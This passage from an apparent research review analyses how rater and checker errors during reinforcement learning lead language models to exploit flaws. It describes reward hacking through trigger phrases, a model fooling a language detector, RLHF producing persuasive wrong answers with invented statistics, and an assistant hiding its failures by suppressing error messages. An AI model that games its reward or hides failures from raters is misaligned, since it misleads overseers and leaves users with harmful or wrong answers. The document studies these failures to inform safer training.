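harmful response: m − (1 − f − Jh) = −J(1 − h)

Perfect ratings would give h and −(1 − h), so rater errors multiply both results by J. On average, training makes harmful responses less probable if J is positive and more probable if J is negative. If J = 0, training doesn't consistently raise or lower their probability.

The method from DeepSeek-R1 also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group this is σ = √[q(1 − q)], where q is now the share of responses that the rater passes. Rad and colleagues show that the harmful share then changes at the rate

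dh/dt = −η (J/σ) h²(1 − h)²

where η is the learning rate. The last factor is small when nearly all responses are of one kind, because training works by comparing the two kinds. With perfect ratings, harm falls about 12 times as fast when half of the responses are harmful as when 5% are.

J no longer cancels out as it did when the reward was the exact probability of passing. A single verdict is partly random, and that randomness adds to the spread of the rewards.

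Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for two passes through 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the unit test results. Here a miss is a wrong program that gets the reward, and a false alarm is a correct program that doesn't. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| J | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Problems solved after training |
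|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as the formula predicts. Rad and colleagues also predict that all runs with a positive J would eventually reach the same accuracy, but training stopped too early to show this.

At J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues connect this with their result that bad answers eventually disappear faster when there are no false alarms. But that result implies the opposite, since the run without false alarms did worse.

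The standard deviation offers a better explanation. When 87% of programs are wrong, σ is 0.44 with a 70% miss rate and only 0.19 with a 70% false-alarm rate, and dividing by a smaller number gives a stronger signal. (In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the signal is only about 25% stronger.)

The same formula implies that, at equal J, false alarms do more damage than misses when most responses are good. If 5% of responses are harmful, J/σ is 2.7 for raters with m = 0.40 and f = 0.02, but 1.2 if the two rates are swapped. So the finding that misses do more damage may not apply to harmful responses in ordinary traffic, at least when errors are random.

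### A drift penalty makes the damage permanent

These experiments left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, training settles at a level of harm that depends on J, so training longer doesn't make up for rating errors.

The standard textbook version of this training, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of drift. Under the best policy, the probability of each response is its original probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is the probability of passing and errors are class-conditional, training multiplies the odds of harm by e^(−J/β). If β is 0.2 and 5% of responses are harmful at the start, training would reduce that share to 0.04% with perfect ratings and to 0.3% with ratings that have a J of 0.58.

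Real models are less predictable than these formulas suggest. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

### When the policy can move toward unseen harm

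The miss rate is an average over the harmful responses the policy currently produces. If raters catch some kinds of harm more often than others, training removes those kinds first, and the average changes.

In the earlier batch of 1,000 responses, raters flagged 77% of the obviously harmful ones, 20% of the subtly harmful ones, 25% of the alarming but benign ones and 1% of the rest. The table's figures come from treating that batch as the range of answers to a single prompt and applying the textbook formula with β at 0.2. The last column adds to the reward a helpfulness score that is 0.5 higher for subtly harmful answers than for all others.

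| | Before training | Safety reward only | Safety and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious harm | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtle harm | 15 | 6 | 71 |
| Alarming but benign | 40 | 13 | 12 |
| Other benign | 910 | 980 | 916 |
| Flagged by raters | 49 | 15 | 27 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 73% | 79% |

With the safety reward alone, the number of harmful responses falls from 50 to seven. It would have fallen to three if raters had missed 40% of every kind of harm. Most of the remaining harm is subtle, so the miss rate rises to 73% and J drops from 0.58 to 0.25, even though the raters have not changed.

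In the last column, harm rises from 50 to 72 while flags fall from 49 to 27. A developer who watched only the flags would conclude that training had nearly halved the harm. As with the compressed scores described earlier, the safety reward penalises subtle harm so little that a modest lead in helpfulness is enough to cause this.

Training can also increase harm when the reward includes no score for helpfulness. If the policy's only answers to a prompt are subtly dangerous ones and frank safety warnings, m is 0.80 and f is 0.25, so J is −0.05 and training favours the dangerous answers. Such prompts can exist even when the average J is 0.58.

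### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that a program can check perfectly, and then built specific faults into the check. The table shows the percentage of new problems that two of the models answered correctly after training. Before training, the two models answered 20.6% and 16.2% correctly.

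| Fault in the check | Type of error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | Miss | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | False alarm | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | False alarm | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | Miss | 69.2 | 54.3 |
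| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Miss | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Miss | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did false alarms tied to a format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a check that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to fool the language detector.

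Misses did much more damage when the models could trigger them. When the check accepted answers within 10% of the right one, the miss rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and progress stalled.

With "python" as the trigger, accuracy collapsed because the models wrote something that looked like Python code and made up its output, rather than just inserting the word into a normal solution. "Certainly" lowered accuracy less because the models could write it before a correct solution.

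To find out what decides the outcome, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. Two properties of a phrase largely predicted the result. One was how often it appeared before training. The other was its conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing it would earn from a perfect check. A negative value means that these answers tend to be worse than others. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

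| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Answers correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Frequent phrases that appeared with wrong answers caused collapse. Phrases that appeared with correct answers led to a plateau whether they were frequent or not. Rare phrases that appeared with wrong answers disappeared before the model could exploit them, so training succeeded.

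A check's initial miss rate was a poor predictor of training results. A check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer passed fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, particularly for OLMo. This was probably because it rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates.

The effect also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. When "python" earned an undeserved reward 80% of the time instead of always, Qwen began to collapse but then partly recovered. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly delayed.

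With a perfect check at every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required a perfect check at every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning.

### Checks that researchers did not break on purpose

Egashira and colleagues introduced their faults deliberately, but some ordinary checks have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one case they describe, an AI judge tended to accept responses that began like a piece of reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another case, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

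Other misses did little harm because the policy never learned to exploit them. For example, incomplete tests for a set of programming problems passed many wrong programs and inflated the reward during training. Accuracy on new problems was unaffected, and the inflation did not grow over 800 steps.

The evidence is fairly narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were math problems. The rewards came from automatic checks, including AI judges, so these studies can't show how often a policy learns to exploit human raters' blind spots.

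### Human raters and persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people. They trained two models, both now long out of date, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest unit tests, which imitated how people check code.

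Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges could read the passage or run the code. Training barely improved correctness, but the judges approved more answers. The table shows how often they accepted wrong ones.

| Task and reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|
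| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which problems the model failed. The judges weren't trying less hard either, since they used the full three minutes for the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training.

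Training on the flawed reward made the model's wrong answers more convincing. The model supported them with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

A later replication casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

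Chandna and colleagues also saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly when they used the original code and the general reward model. They then repeated the training with a newer policy model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward increased. When they restored the short passages but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, though it still didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text alone doesn't explain the original pattern.

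The critics tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original researchers defend their set-up as realistic in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that many companies cut long texts because they lack computing power, and that people with little time can't check a long passage either.

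The human results still show that training can produce wrong answers that people find harder to detect. They are poor evidence that this happens when the policy could earn the same reward by answering correctly. The study may be most relevant to questions that the policy can't answer and raters can't check, such as the safe dose of an obscure drug.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language that disregards the truth, provides some independent support. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, and all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured became more common. But these four categories describe how responses were worded, not how often raters accepted something false.

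### Looking good and being good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain mathematically why training can push a policy in this direction. Their raters see only part of what an AI system does, form a belief about the rest, and judge the expected result. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which its behaviour looks better to raters than it is, counting zero wherever it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the same in the other direction. It follows that

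apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Training on these ratings selects the policy with the highest apparent value. If another policy has the highest true value, the selected policy must look better than that policy while being worse. Raters must therefore overestimate the selected policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case "deceptive inflation". They call the second "overjustification" because the policy gives up true value to make its good work visible.

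In one example of deceptive inflation, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. A rater who sees no message about a program can't tell whether its installation failed silently or the assistant never tried to install it. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, the policy learns to hide its failures. It can learn this without intending to deceive, because hidden failures earn more reward than visible ones.

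Knowing exactly how raters form their beliefs doesn't always solve the problem. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so we can't learn from the ratings how much the rater would object to the suppression. In three of four simulated cases, training that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best policy and ordinary training did not.

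For pass-or-flag ratings, let a benign response be worth 1 and a harmful one 0. Raters overestimate a response exactly when they miss its harm, and underestimate it exactly when they raise a false alarm. The equation becomes

share passed = (1 − h) + hm − (1 − h)f

In the earlier table, training for both safety and helpfulness raised the number of passes from 951 to 973, even though benign responses fell from 950 to 928. Missed harms rose from 20 to 57, and false alarms fell from 19 to 12.

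The theorem compares the trained policy with the best possible policy, not with the policy before training, so it doesn't imply that training always increases missed harm. With the safety reward alone, the number of missed harms fell from 20 to about five, although the miss rate rose.

### From wrong answers to harmful ones

The equations apply to harm as well as correctness, because they assume only two classes of response and a rater's verdict on each. The experimental findings may also carry over, depending on how much reward the policy can earn without exploiting rater errors. A policy that can't solve an arithmetic problem has no reliable way to earn reward honestly, but one that can't answer a dangerous question safely can usually refuse. When safety is the only goal, this should make training less likely to favor harmful answers that raters miss. When helpfulness also counts, a refusal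 may earn less reward than such an answer.

Human raters are also less consistent than the faulty checks. They might miss a subtle harm 60% of the time, while the check in the main experiment accepted every answer containing "python". The runs in which the trigger worked only half the time suggest that this inconsistency offers some protection.

But the policy usually trains against a reward model, which gives the same response the same score every time. If raters miss some kind of harm 60% of the time, and the developer rewards every response that the reward model gives more than a 50% chance of passing, the policy earns the reward for that harm every time instead of 60% of the time. Using the probability of passing as the reward avoids this, as does NOPO, which doesn't reward passes directly. Neither method penalises harm that raters never flag.

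Confident wording is a plausible trigger for human raters, since it led crowdworkers to miss factual errors in the earlier experiment. A policy could easily learn to sound more certain. Because the cautious answers contained fewer errors, caution would have what Egashira and colleagues call a positive conditional advantage, and training would remove that caution.

A collapse would also be harder to notice with harm than with arithmetic, because judgments of harm have no answer key that a program could use to count correct answers at every step. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If the apparent miss rate rose during training, some of the rise could therefore reflect unstable labels rather than better-hidden harm.

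### Why measured error rates go stale

A developer who measures m before training learns how often raters miss the original policy's harmful responses. In the earlier example, raters missed 40% of those responses, but 73% or 79% of the trained policy's harmful responses. A correction that still assumed 40% would overestimate how reliable most of the later passes are.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar change in an AI checker that had no reference answers. It missed 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% of those from strong ones. This comparison didn't involve training a policy, so it shows only that the miss rate depends on which model wrote the answers. They also describe a policy trained on a weak medical judge's verdicts. Of the newly credited criteria, 39% were credited wrongly at first and 65% later. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

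The reward model's accuracy can go out of date in the same way. Lukas, summarising a 2025 paper with Leon Lang and others, gives the example of harmful answers written in a very unusual style, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. If one in 100,000 training examples has this style, a reward model could give every such answer the highest possible score and add at most 0.001 percentage points to its average error. A policy that came across the style during training could then learn to produce only answers of this kind.

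Ruling this out in general would require the average error to be smaller than a quantity proportional to the probability of the rarest response in the training data. For language models, that is too small to achieve. This worst-case result shows that a low average error doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will find the worst possible flaw.

Measuring the miss rate again requires auditing responses from the current policy, which gets harder as harm becomes rarer. In the original batch, experts had to read about 475 passed responses to find ten misses. After training on the safety reward alone, they would have to read about 1,900. They would also need a way to recognise the subtle harms that now make up most of the remaining harm.

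Collecting new ratings during training helps with harms that were rare in the original data but that raters can recognise. An odd style full of emojis probably wouldn't fool raters for long. But if raters can't tell that a dose is dangerous, the reward model will learn the same mistake again from their new ratings.
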